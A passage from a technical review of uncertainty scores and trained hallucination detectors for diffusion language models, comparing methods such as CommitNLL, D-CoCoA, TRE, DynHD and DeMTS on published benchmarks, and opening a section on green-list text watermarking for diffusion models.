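Perplexity is little better than discarding answers at random, while KLE, which needs no probabilities, transfers well. Perplexity's weak result seems partly due to when the study recorded the probabilities. For the AR methods, it took them from the final denoising step, when most of the answer is already visible and almost any token that fits it looks probable. MMLU answers are a single letter, so the rest of the answer can't inflate its probability, and there perplexity reached 0.34 with LLaDA and 0.56 with Dream. Recording each token's probability when the model committed to it instead raised LLaDA's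 mean over all eight datasets from 0.09 to 0.33.

The best time to measure probabilities may depend on the setup. On GSM8K, Li and colleagues found that LLaDA's probabilities from the finished text ranked solutions better than those recorded during generation. In this study, by contrast, perplexity had a PRR of 0.04 on GSM8K, compared with 0.30 for the commitment probabilities. The two studies used different versions of LLaDA and different samplers, and it is unclear which difference matters.

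Another remedy keeps the samples but replaces the answer's likelihood with an estimate based on the ELBO. CoCoA then reached 0.38 on LLaDA, the best result there for any method that needs no labelled answers. The replacement did not always improve results, although Vazhentsev and colleagues write that it helps across all methods and datasets. In their own results, it lowered semantic entropy's mean on Dream from 0.26 to 0.15, and its PRR on MMLU with LLaDA from 0.42 to 0.09.

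Scoring the answers with GPT-2, as in generative perplexity, gave a mean PRR of just 0.05. GPT-2 measures how fluent an answer is, and a wrong answer can be fluent.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the model fills three masks in three steps. The draft at each step is the most probable token at every open position, together with the tokens already in place. (The probabilities are invented.)

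| Step | Visible at the start | Draft | New predictions | Token kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three masks | by Percy Shelley | by 0.6, Percy 0.5, Shelley 0.9 | Shelley |
| 2 | Two masks, "Shelley" | by Mary Shelley | by 0.7, Mary 0.6 | by |
| 3 | "by", a mask, "Shelley" | by Mary Shelley | Mary 0.8 | Mary |

The commitment negative log-likelihood averages the surprise of each token at the moment the sampler keeps it:

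CommitNLL = −(1/L) Σ log p(token i | text visible when the sampler fills position i)

For probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the average negative log-probability is −(log 0.9 + log 0.7 + log 0.8) / 3, or 0.228. It requires no extra network passes, because the sampler has already computed these probabilities.

The Monte Carlo negative log-likelihood (MCNLL) is the negative of the ELBO estimate, computed on the model's own answer. As before, each random masking of l tokens gives an estimate equal to those tokens' summed surprise times L / l.

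Masking only "Mary" gives 3 × 0.223 = 0.669. Masking "by" and "Mary" gives 3/2 × (0.357 + 0.511) = 1.301. The estimate from these two maskings is their average, 0.985, or 0.328 per token. Using 128 maskings instead of the study's 16 usually brought no improvement.

Three signals need only counting:

- The number of function evaluations (NFE) is the number of times the denoiser runs, which is 3 here. It is informative only if the sampler can fill several positions at once when it is confident, because otherwise it depends only on the length.
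- The remasking score is the average number of predictions that the sampler rejects per step. It rejects two at the first step, one at the second and none at the third, so the score is 1.
- The flip count is the number of times the most probable token at a position changes between steps, divided by the length. "Percy" changes to "Mary" once, so it is 1/3.

Average dissimilarity (AD) compares the meaning of each draft with that of the final text:

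AD = (1/T) Σ D(draft at step t, final text)

T is the number of steps, and D comes from a small network trained to rate how similar two texts are. If D is 0.6 for "by Percy Shelley" and 0 for the two other drafts, AD is 0.2. A high value means that the drafts differed from the final answer for much of the run.

Others had already proposed related measures. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) define temporal semantic entropy, which groups the drafts by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups:

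TSE = −Σ P_k log P_k

P_k is the total probability of the drafts in group k. If the three drafts above count equally, the groups have weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the entropy is 0.64. *Guiding Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Entropy* (2025) measures entropy at the token level instead. It defines State Entropy as the average entropy of the predictions at the masked positions, and Path Entropy as the integral of State Entropy over the whole run. Vazhentsev and colleagues include a similar signal, trajectory entropy, which averages over all positions in a block, filled or not.

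### Multiplying two signals

D-CoCoA adapts CoCoA to diffusion models by using drafts from a single run in place of separately sampled answers. It has a local and a global version:

D-CoCoA-L = CommitNLL × AD, with AD computed within each block

D-CoCoA-G = MCNLL per token × NFE × AD, with AD computed over the full text

In the example, the local score is 0.228 × 0.2 = 0.046 and the global score is 0.328 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.197. These scores are meaningful only for ranking answers. Because each score is a product, an answer gets a high uncertainty score only if its tokens were improbable and its drafts also disagreed with the final text.

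| Mean PRR over eight datasets | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommitNLL | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trajectory entropy | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| MCNLL | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | – |
| NFE | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Remasking | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Flip count | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AD, full text | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| D-CoCoA-L | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
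| D-CoCoA-G | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

On LLaDA and Dream, D-CoCoA comes close to KLE without sampling more answers. Multiplying CommitNLL by the dissimilarity improves the mean by 0.08 on Dream, but only by 0.02 on LLaDA and 0.01 on ReFusion, and lowers it by 0.01 on DiffusionGemma. On ReFusion and DiffusionGemma, trajectory entropy alone does slightly better than either version of D-CoCoA. KLE's 0.39 on ReFusion is well ahead of every signal in the table.

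The dissimilarity signal works poorly on mathematics. On GSM8K, its PRR was 0.03 with LLaDA and −0.09 with DiffusionGemma, while counting denoiser calls gave 0.29 and 0.39. An early draft of a worked solution is bound to differ from the finished one, whether or not the solution is right. This is probably why the global version, D-CoCoA-G, needs the number of calls. Without that number, its PRR on GSM8K with LLaDA falls from 0.19 to −0.01, and its mean PRR over all datasets falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

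Answer length may partly explain why the counts and MCNLL flag wrong answers. Longer answers usually take more steps and have a higher total negative log-likelihood, and on GSM8K a long solution often means the problem is hard. Dividing MCNLL by the number of tokens helps in some cases and hurts in others. It lowered PRR on GSM8K with LLaDA from 0.23 to −0.02, but raised Dream's mean PRR over all datasets from 0.24 to 0.36.

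Comparing the drafts with one another is a poor substitute for comparing each draft with the final text. Giving KLE the drafts instead of separate samples lowered its mean on LLaDA from 0.36 to −0.06. KLE treats all its inputs as equally serious candidate answers, but a first draft made from a row of masks is a poor candidate.

### A hundredth of the cost

According to Vazhentsev and colleagues, D-CoCoA-L adds about one hundredth as much running time as KLE or the ELBO version of CoCoA. Its advantage is even larger when measured by the number of arithmetic operations, which doesn't depend on the hardware. KLE needed about 1,870 trillion extra operations for a GSM8K answer and 95 trillion for a TriviaQA answer, while D-CoCoA-L needed about 3.9 trillion and 0.2 trillion. These are averages over only ten answers per dataset, but the difference is far too large for the small sample to matter.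 KLE has to generate every extra sample with the diffusion model, whereas D-CoCoA-L only runs the small similarity network once per draft. D-CoCoA-G needs more computation than D-CoCoA-L because MCNLL requires its own passes through the diffusion model.

A user who can spare some computation can combine the two approaches. Adding one sampled answer to D-CoCoA-L raised its mean PRR on LLaDA from 0.35 to 0.37, and adding two raised it to 0.38, level with the ELBO version of CoCoA. Ten samples gave no further gain. Most of the benefit was on the translations and GSM8K, where one sample raised the PRR from 0.23 to 0.31.

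The study also reports ECE for LLaDA. CommitNLL had the lowest average, 0.14, followed by D-CoCoA-L at 0.15, while KLE had 0.26. The researchers calculated these figures after rescaling each set of scores so that the lowest and highest on a dataset became 0 and 1. A user couldn't rescale the score for a single new answer this way without scores from earlier ones, and one extreme score could shift all the others. CommitNLL's ECE also ranged from 0.02 on GSM8K to 0.37 on TriviaQA. The low averages are therefore weak evidence that the scores would work as probabilities.

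### What the theorem guarantees

Vazhentsev and colleagues justify the dissimilarity signal with a theorem. It states that the expected AD is never greater than the masked diffusion loss, which is the ELBO with its sign reversed. The proof considers one step at a time:

1. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its best guess at the whole text, given the tokens visible so far. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − p.
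2. For any probability, 1 − p is at most −log p.
3. The best guess is the most probable text, so −log p is at most the average negative log-probability of a text drawn from the same distribution.
4. This average is in turn at most the sum of the expected losses at the masked positions.

Averaging over the steps gives the bound.

The theorem assumes perfect calibration, but a real model can be far from it, as LLaDA's overconfidence on mathematics shows. Vazhentsev and colleagues show that for a miscalibrated model, the bound needs an extra term equal to the average gap between the probability the model gives its best guess and that guess's true probability. Nobody can calculate this gap, because the true distribution is unknown.

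The theorem also assumes an ideal similarity measure, for which D is exactly 0 when two texts mean the same and 1 when they don't. The network in the experiments gives intermediate values and can be wrong. The proof also uses the most probable text as a whole, while a real draft combines the most probable token at each position, which can produce mismatches like "she sell". Finally, the theorem's expectation is over real texts with random masks, but a user would apply the score to the model's own answers, with masks in positions the sampler chose.

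Even if every assumption held, the bound would often be uninformative. With the ideal measure, AD can't exceed 1, but the loss is summed over the whole text. For a 20-token answer with a loss of 0.2 per token, the theorem guarantees only that AD is at most 4.

More importantly, a bound on the average AD doesn't show that the signal ranks individual answers correctly. Suppose a right answer has an AD of 0.1, a wrong one has 0.5, and the average loss is 0.4. The average AD is 0.3, which satisfies the bound. Swapping the two AD values would leave the average unchanged, but the signal would then favor the wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem gives no guarantee for individual answers, so the evidence for the signal is its PRR, which is modest on three of the four models.

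### Answers written in one step

On MMLU, LLaDA writes its one-letter answer in a single step, so there are no earlier drafts to compare it with. The three counting signals each had a PRR of 0.02, and average dissimilarity had −0.05. CommitNLL, which doesn't need a sequence of drafts, had a PRR of 0.47. Dream produced informative drafts on MMLU, and average dissimilarity reached 0.71 for that model.

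D-CoCoA-L still had a PRR of 0.46 on MMLU with LLaDA, but this result depends on its similarity measure being imperfect. An ideal measure would give every one-step answer a dissimilarity of 0, so the product would also be 0 and all the answers would tie. The real measure apparently gives small positive values that hardly vary between answers, so CommitNLL determines the ranking.

Multiple-choice tests are an extreme case, but the same problem could affect other tasks as samplers improve. Filling more tokens per step makes a diffusion model faster but leaves fewer drafts to compare.

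### A model without masks

DiffusionGemma has no mask token, so the researchers couldn't hide part of an answer and have the model restore it. This rules out MCNLL and every method that uses it, so D-CoCoA-G uses CommitNLL for this model instead. CommitNLL is also an awkward fit, because DiffusionGemma doesn't commit to each token at a single moment.

DiffusionGemma was the only one of the four models on which a signal from a single run beat every sampling method. Trajectory entropy had a mean PRR of 0.35 and D-CoCoA-G had 0.34, while the best sampling method, EigenScore, had 0.32. EigenScore measures how much the network's internal representations vary across several sampled answers.

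However, the best signal depended heavily on the task. On GSM8K, the remasking score alone had a PRR of 0.56, compared with 0.03 for D-CoCoA-L. Combining signals with a fixed formula can therefore mask a strong signal with a weak one. Without labelled answers, a user cannot tell which signal to trust on a new task.

### Entropy at the moment of commitment

Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, propose a simpler score, temporal-weighted revealing entropy. At each step, it takes only the positions that the sampler fills at that step and adds up the entropies of their distributions. Later steps count more:

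TRE = Σ over steps t of (t/T) × Σ H(position i), for the positions filled at step t

Suppose that in the *Frankenstein* example the entropies at commitment are 0.4 for "Shelley", 0.8 for "by" and 0.6 for "Mary". The score is 1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6, or about 1.27. A higher score means a greater risk of error.

The researchers chose this formula after comparing the entropy of right and wrong answers during generation. Entropy was almost the same in both groups for most of the run, then differed sharply near the end. In one case, the right answer was "Vince Cable" but the model wrote "Grant Sunab". The tokens of the invented name came late in generation, and their entropy was much higher than that of the earlier tokens.

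The tests used LLaDA and Dream on trivia, on questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) and on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), with 64 and 128 generation steps. These are the average AUROCs:

| Method | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.549 | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.559 | 0.628 |
| EigenScore | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| TRE | 0.827 | 0.811 |

TRE performs far better than the other methods that need no training, and it requires only one run. The table has no perplexity figure for Dream. Weng and colleagues explain that they couldn't reliably obtain the model's token-level scores, which is puzzling because calculating the entropy for TRE requires the same token distributions.

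The weighting that gives TRE its name contributes little. With equal weights, LLaDA's AUROC on trivia falls from 0.822 to 0.811, and on common-sense questions it stays at 0.790. The choice of positions matters much more. On trivia, averaging entropy over all positions late in the run gave 0.640, and averaging it over positions filled earlier gave 0.539. With equal weights, TRE is close to CommitNLL, since both measure uncertainty when a token is committed. But TRE uses the entropy of the whole distribution rather than the probability of the chosen token, and takes a sum rather than an average.

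D-CoCoA has an optional weighting that does the opposite, giving early drafts more influence than late ones. It also made little difference, changing the mean PRR on LLaDA by 0.01 or less. The two schemes don't contradict each other, because one weights disagreement between drafts and the other weights uncertainty about tokens. Neither result suggests that users need to worry much about the weights.

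Weng and colleagues prefer the sum because it reflects both how uncertain the tokens are and how many uncertain tokens the answer contains, but it also tends to grow with the length of the answer. If wrong answers tend to be longer, part of TRE's success could come from detecting length, and the published comparison has no baseline that uses length alone. The researchers also note that TRE may miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

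### Can the two sets of results be compared?

TRE's AUROCs above 0.8 can't be compared directly with the much lower ones in the D-CoCoA study, where the averages on DiffusionGemma, for example, were 0.631 for D-CoCoA-G and 0.635 for CommitNLL. The two studies share only one dataset, TriviaQA, and one model, Dream. Half of the datasets in the larger study consist of translations and summaries, which may be harder to judge than short factual answers.

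The studies also used different methods to label answers right or wrong. For trivia, Vazhentsev and colleagues used an automatic score of factual consistency. Weng and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether each answer matched the reference. If it judged an answer wrong, they asked again, and they dropped the answer if the second judgment differed. Dropping these answers probably makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes some borderline cases, which would tend to raise every method's AUROC.

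The set-up can change which method does better. With Dream on trivia, Weng and colleagues found that semantic entropy clearly beat EigenScore, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.660 at 128 steps, while Vazhentsev and colleagues found the opposite order, with PRRs of 0.58 and 0.65. Because the order changes between the studies, we can't tell from their absolute scores whether TRE is better than D-CoCoA, and neither study tested the other's method. Computing TRE, CommitNLL and the answer's length on the same answers would be a way to find out with little compute, since all three come from a single run.

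### Answers that settle on the wrong result

Every signal based on drafts relies on the assumption that a model changes its answer more often when its final answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that this is true on average, with correct answers having lower temporal semantic entropy on all four of their benchmarks. They compared group averages and did not report an AUROC for individual answers.

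Their results also show that a model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. With an output length of 128 tokens, LLaDA's final answer was right on 68.5% of GSM8K questions, but a right answer appeared at some step on 80.5% of them. In one case, the model had the right answer, 25, at step 55 of 64 but ended with 2. Voting among the drafts recovered only a small part of this loss, raising accuracy by 1.5% on average. The 80.5% figure relies on hindsight, because it counts a question as solved if any of the 64 drafts was right.

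*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) tests whether one run can predict how much repeated runs would disagree. The study used two versions each of LLaDA and Dream on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with 20 runs per question. It measured how much of the final text was already in place at four points during a run. A simple classifier used these four measurements to predict whether the remaining runs would produce more than one answer. Its AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.753 for a classifier given only the model and benchmark. Training the classifier requires repeated runs but no correct answers.

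The relationship was weaker for answers longer than one token, and it was not statistically significant on GSM8K. For a one-token answer, how early the text settles depends only on when the sampler fills that token. This makes the measure closer to a confidence score than to a record of changing drafts.

The runs also rarely disagreed, with all 20 giving the same answer on 84% of the 1,600 combinations of model and question. The most common answer was wrong on about 580 combinations, but the runs disagreed on only 256. So at least 55% of the wrong answers were the same in every run, and comparing runs could not have flagged them. A single run's trajectory might still have flagged some of them, but in 78 of the wrong cases the text also settled early. Amador Díaz López calls these cases "stable-wrong", and all 20 runs agreed in 77 of them.

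## Can a detector be trained on the denoising steps?

A classifier trained on labelled answers can learn which signals from a denoising run are reliable, instead of combining them by a fixed formula. Researchers have built several such detectors for masked diffusion models, and the best average AUROC on short factual questions is about 0.87. But in a test on a wider mix of tasks, two of them, TraceDet and DynHD, did only about as well as a simple score that needs no training.

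### A grid of entropies

The detectors all start from a record of the entropy of the denoiser's distribution at every position and step. With 128 positions and 128 steps, this gives a grid of 16,384 numbers per answer. Researchers have the model answer a couple of thousand questions, save the grid for each answer, and label the answer as correct or hallucinated. They then train a classifier to estimate the probability of hallucination from the grid. Running the trained classifier requires no extra passes through the diffusion model.

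A classifier with thousands of inputs and fewer than 2,000 training answers could easily fit noise, so each method reduces the grid differently.

### TraceDet selects steps

Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, treat the denoising run as a trace of actions and look for the part that best reveals a hallucination. A transformer reads the entropies step by step and learns which steps to keep. The selection follows the information bottleneck principle, which in its usual form maximizes

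I(S; y) − β · I(S; full trace)

Here S is the selected part, y is the label, I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), and β sets the strength of the penalty for keeping too much. This penalty favors dropping steps that don't help the classifier predict the label.

### DynHD compares a run with its expected course

Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DynHD*, argue that TraceDet overlooks a problem with positions. A short answer fills only a few of the available positions, and the rest hold padding. Suppose an answer has four tokens in 64 positions, and a wrong name raises the entropy of one token by 1. The average over all 64 positions rises by only 0.016, while the average over the four real tokens rises by 0.25. DynHD works as follows:

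1. At each step, it removes padding and other structural tokens.
2. It reduces the remaining entropies to three numbers: the mean, the maximum and the mean of the k highest.
3. A small network predicts what these three numbers should be at each step if the answer is correct, given the question. It trains only on correct answers.
4. A second network receives the observed numbers, the predicted ones and the change from one step to the next. It learns how much weight to give each step and outputs a probability of hallucination.

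Training adds two penalties that push wrong answers away from the expected course and towards a late rise in entropy. For example, when asked who had a 1970s number-one hit with "Kiss You All Over", the model named the Village People instead of Exile. The entropy rose again near the end of that run, whereas it fell steadily in correct examples.

The researchers tested DynHD without some of its parts. These are average AUROCs over three question sets, for LLaDA with 128 steps:

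| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full DynHD | 0.841 |
| Without the penalty based on the expected course | 0.833 |
| Without the penalty based on late rises | 0.833 |
| Equal weight for every step | 0.821 |
| Without removing padding | 0.748 |
| TraceDet, for comparison | 0.724 |

DynHD loses most of its advantage over TraceDet if it keeps the padding. Learning which steps matter adds only two points, which fits the earlier finding that the choice of positions matters more than the weighting of steps. There is less evidence for the most distinctive part of the method, the comparison with an expected course. Removing its penalty lowers performance by less than one point, and none of the published variants removes the expected course itself.

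### DeMTS keeps both dimensions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *DeMTS* that selecting steps or summarizing positions discards the relations between tokens. In some wrong answers, a few tokens stay uncertain late in the run while the rest settle. In others, one unstable token seems to disturb the tokens connected with it. DeMTS therefore treats the grid as a multivariate time series, a set of quantities that change together over time.

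Token positions make poor variables for this purpose, because position 5 may hold a surname in one answer and a comma in the next. DeMTS replaces them with 32 or 48 learned variables:

1. It standardizes the entropies within each step by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. It assigns each position to the learned variables by degrees, using the standardized entropy, an embedding of the token in its context and the position itself.
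3. It averages the positions assigned to each variable, which gives one series per variable. Two penalties keep this averaging from flattening or reversing changes in entropy.
4. An attention layer exchanges information between the variables at each step, with a weight that grows from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. A second attention layer follows each variable over time, and a small classifier gives the result.

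With standardized entropies, the detector learns which tokens are unusually uncertain but not how uncertain the model is overall. For example, entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and so do entropies of 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.9. Even so, using the raw entropies lowered the average AUROC on LLaDA from 0.873 to 0.835.

The embeddings may make up for some of the lost information, but they also give the detector access to the answer's content, so it could learn which topics or wordings tend to go with errors. The published ablations do not include a version without embeddings, so they cannot show how much of the performance comes from the denoising trajectory.

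Zhang and colleagues describe two other detectors. TDGNet represents the relations between tokens as a graph that changes over the run, and HIVE selects evidence from the network's internal states.

### Comparing the published scores

The papers on DynHD and DeMTS use LLaDA and Dream, each with 64 and 128 steps. The questions come from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA.

| Detector | TriviaQA (LLaDA, 128 steps) | HotpotQA (LLaDA, 128 steps) | CommonsenseQA (LLaDA, 128 steps) | LLaDA, all settings | Dream, all settings |
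|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | 0.739 | 0.661 | 0.772 | 0.720 | 0.808 |
| DynHD | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.815 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| DeMTS | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.851 | 0.873 | 0.874 |

The scores for TraceDet and DynHD come from the DynHD paper, and those for DeMTS come from the DeMTS paper. DynHD's lead over TraceDet is large on LLaDA but only 3.5 points on Dream. TraceDet is slightly ahead in two of the six Dream settings.

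DeMTS's lead over DynHD is less certain than it looks in the table. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label the answers and tested on 300 per dataset. Zhang and colleagues used other labels and 200 test answers, yet they list the same 12 scores for TraceDet as Qian and colleagues, and their scores for DynHD differ by at most 0.002. They probably took these figures from the earlier work rather than rerunning the detectors. If so, the table compares detectors that were tested on different answers with different labels. With 200 answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.87 also has a standard error of about 0.026, so chance could account for much of a three-point difference.

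Neither paper compares its detector with answer length or with confidence at commitment. On the same three question sets, the untrained entropy score TRE did better than TraceDet on average and came within a few points of DynHD. Yanyu Qian, Yue Tan and Yixin Liu worked on DynHD, DeMTS and TRE, so a test by a different group is especially useful.

### A wider test

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained TraceDet and DynHD on four diffusion models and eight datasets, alongside supervised detectors designed for autoregressive models. For each dataset, they trained the detectors on 1,000 labelled answers to questions of the same kind, or 500 for GSM8K and XSum.

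The AR detectors use the network's internal signals. TAD (Trainable Attention-based Dependency) is a linear model that uses each token's attention to earlier tokens, and those earlier tokens' probabilities, to predict whether the token is correct. Lookback Lens compares attention to the prompt with attention to the generated text. SAPLMA reads the internal representation of the last answer token, and SATRMD measures how far the tokens' representations lie from those in the training data.

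| Mean PRR | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| DynHD | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| TAD | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| SAPLMA | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| SATRMD | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| CommitNLL, untrained | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

TraceDet and DynHD perform about as well as CommitNLL, which only averages the surprise of each token when the model commits to it. On every model, at least one detector designed for AR models does better than CommitNLL, though the best one varies.

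On DiffusionGemma, TAD has no score for MMLU, so its 0.43 is an average over the other seven datasets. Over the same seven, TraceDet averages 0.21 and DynHD 0.29, so the gap between TAD and these two is slightly wider than the table shows.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference from the earlier scores comes from the metric. Doubling the AUROC and subtracting 1 puts it roughly on a scale similar to PRR's, so DynHD's 0.84 becomes 0.68. But TAD's lead over the diffusion detectors can't come from a difference in metrics, because that comparison uses PRR throughout.

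The mix of tasks explains much more. These are the PRRs on DiffusionGemma by type of task:

| Task | TraceDet | DynHD | TAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (XSum, SamSum) | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Translation (WMT14, WMT19) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Questions and mathematics (CoQA, TriviaQA, GSM8K) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.49 | – |

DynHD nearly matches TAD on questions and mathematics. Almost all of the gap between them comes from summaries and translations, which DynHD's developers never tested. TraceDet and DynHD do poorly on summaries with every model, averaging between −0.08 and 0.11, while TAD averages between 0.23 and 0.46. A summary can begin in many acceptable ways, so high entropy may reflect a free choice of wording rather than a likely error.

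A detector's performance also depends on the model, but not in a simple way. DiffusionGemma has no masks and needs far fewer steps, so its grids look quite different from those of LLaDA with 128 steps. This may have hurt TraceDet, which had its lowest mean on DiffusionGemma. But DynHD did slightly better on DiffusionGemma than on LLaDA or ReFusion. TAD lost its advantage on Dream, where its PRR on MMLU was 0.02 and its overall mean was below TraceDet's.

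TriviaQA appears in both sets of tests, so it allows a closer comparison. In the tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, TraceDet beat DynHD on three of the four models, for example by 0.68 to 0.51 on Dream, although DynHD had won the original comparison on LLaDA by a wide margin. Padding may explain the difference, because Vazhentsev and colleagues limited trivia answers to 20 tokens and had the masked models generate them in blocks of five, which leaves far less padding for DynHD to remove. They also let the sampler fill several positions at once, so the runs were shorter. CommitNLL matched TraceDet's 0.68 on Dream without any training.

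### New questions and new models

A detector is most useful if it works on questions for which nobody has labelled answers. Both papers therefore trained detectors on one question set and tested them on another:

| Training set → test set | TraceDet | DynHD | DeMTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA → HotpotQA | 0.731 | 0.854 | 0.822 |
| TriviaQA → CommonsenseQA | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.702 |
| HotpotQA → TriviaQA | 0.574 | 0.733 | 0.741 |
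| HotpotQA → CommonsenseQA | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| CommonsenseQA → TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.748 |
| CommonsenseQA → HotpotQA | 0.662 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Average | 0.663 | 0.729 | 0.735 |

DynHD's score did not drop when it was trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA, but it fell by more than ten points in the reverse direction. On average, DynHD and DeMTS both lost well over ten points, which leaves them below TRE's averages on the same question sets. Weng and colleagues cite this weakness, along with the cost of labelling, to argue for scores that need no training.

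The tasks in these tests are also fairly similar, and all have short answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested every supervised detector on the kind of data it was trained on, and describe the results as an upper bound. They cite earlier work in which such detectors did much worse on unfamiliar data.

Neither DynHD nor DeMTS has a published test of transfer between diffusion models. DeMTS would be hard to transfer because its embeddings are specific to one model's internal representation. Entropies are easier to transfer, but their normal level and rate of decline may differ between models. DynHD learns the expected course of entropy from one model's correct answers.

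### Who decides what counts as a hallucination?

GPT-4o mini labelled the answers for DynHD by comparing them with the reference answer and with its own knowledge. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, its labels matched human judgments 94% of the time. If the other 6% were random errors spread evenly over equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.94. Systematic errors could instead raise the measured AUROC, because a detector could learn to reproduce GPT-4o mini's mistakes, which would be scored as correct.

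DeMTS used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to label the answers to TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and a program to compare the chosen option with the correct one on CommonsenseQA. Qwen3-8B was instructed to count an answer as hallucinated if it was garbled, or if it was factually correct but didn't answer the question. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns partly to detect broken or irrelevant output, which may be easier to recognize than a fluent false statement.

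The detectors output probabilities, and cross-entropy training favors calibrated ones. But the results for DynHD and DeMTS include only AUROC, so the calibration of these two detectors is unknown.

### Changing the sampler

The number of steps usually makes only a small difference to a detector's AUROC. The largest change was for TraceDet on TriviaQA with Dream, where the AUROC fell from 0.867 with 64 steps to 0.781 with 128. DynHD's largest change was about 0.05 and DeMTS's about 0.04. The papers sometimes describe 64 and 128 as generation lengths, so the number of positions may have changed too.

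Qian and colleagues also varied LLaDA's rule for choosing which predictions to remask, including rules based on confidence and entropy, and found that DynHD remained competitive. A harder test would be to train a detector under one rule or number of steps and use it under another. If the detector didn't work under the new settings, a company that sped up its sampler would need to collect new runs and retrain it.

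The detectors also need access to the inside of the model. They use entropies computed while the sampler runs, which the finished text doesn't contain, and DeMTS also needs embeddings. A customer who receives only text from a hosted model would have to use repeated sampling instead.

### Unsupported claims in long text

Nearly all the evidence for the diffusion detectors comes from short answers with one fact to check. Qian and colleagues list long summaries, conversations, mathematics and code among the tasks that still need testing. The wider test covers some of these, but its summaries have at most 128 tokens, and each gets a single score.

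A single score is much less useful for long text. If a report contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, there is about a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. Even a perfect detector would therefore flag most such reports, without showing the reader which claim to check.

Finding the false claim in an answer would require labels for individual claims and a score for the tokens that express each one. The original grid records where the uncertainty was, but DynHD reduces each step to three numbers and DeMTS mixes positions into learned variables, so both would need changes to locate an error. TAD may be a better starting point because it already predicts the correctness of each token, but its results on diffusion models are also for whole answers.

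## How can text be watermarked when tokens arrive in any order?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a program adds while a model generates text, so that someone with a secret key can later recognize the output. The detectors in the last section need entropies from inside the model, but a watermark detector needs only the finished text and the key. It doesn't use likelihoods, so it can work on text from models that don't provide next-token probabilities. Adding the pattern is harder, because the usual method uses the previous token when choosing the next one, and a diffusion model may not have filled the previous position yet.

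### Counting green tokens

The best-known watermark is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced for AR models in 2023. Before each token, the program does the following:

1. It combines the secret key with the previous token (or several) to seed a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green part and a red part, often half each.
3. It adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, then samples as usual.

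With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the green tokens have a total probability of 0.5, that total rises to 0.88. But if the model gives one red token a probability of 0.99, the green total rises only from 0.01 to 0.07. Predictable text such as computer code therefore carries a weak watermark, unless δ is large enough to spoil the code.

The detector recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. In text without the watermark, a token is green with probability γ, the green share of the vocabulary. For G green tokens out of n, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *DMark*, give the standard test as

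z = (G − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Suppose that 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ = 0.5. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. A score at least that high occurs by chance in about one in 90,000 texts. The same share of green tokens in a text a quarter as long would give z = 2.12, and a score at least that high occurs by chance in about one in 60 texts.

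This calculation treats the tokens as independent, but a phrase that occurs five times has the same colors each time. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts each combination of context and token only once. Many researchers also set the threshold from scores on real unwatermarked text instead of from the formula.

### When the previous token is missing

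The simplest way to adapt the watermark to diffusion is to apply it only to tokens whose left neighbor is already in place. When Wu and colleagues tried this with LLaDA, only 67% of tokens qualified. If watermarking all of a text's 200 tokens would make 65% of them green, watermarking only 67% of the tokens gives about 120 green tokens instead of 130, and z falls from 4.24 to about 2.8. Across three diffusion models and two datasets, this adaptation detected between 50% and 71% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

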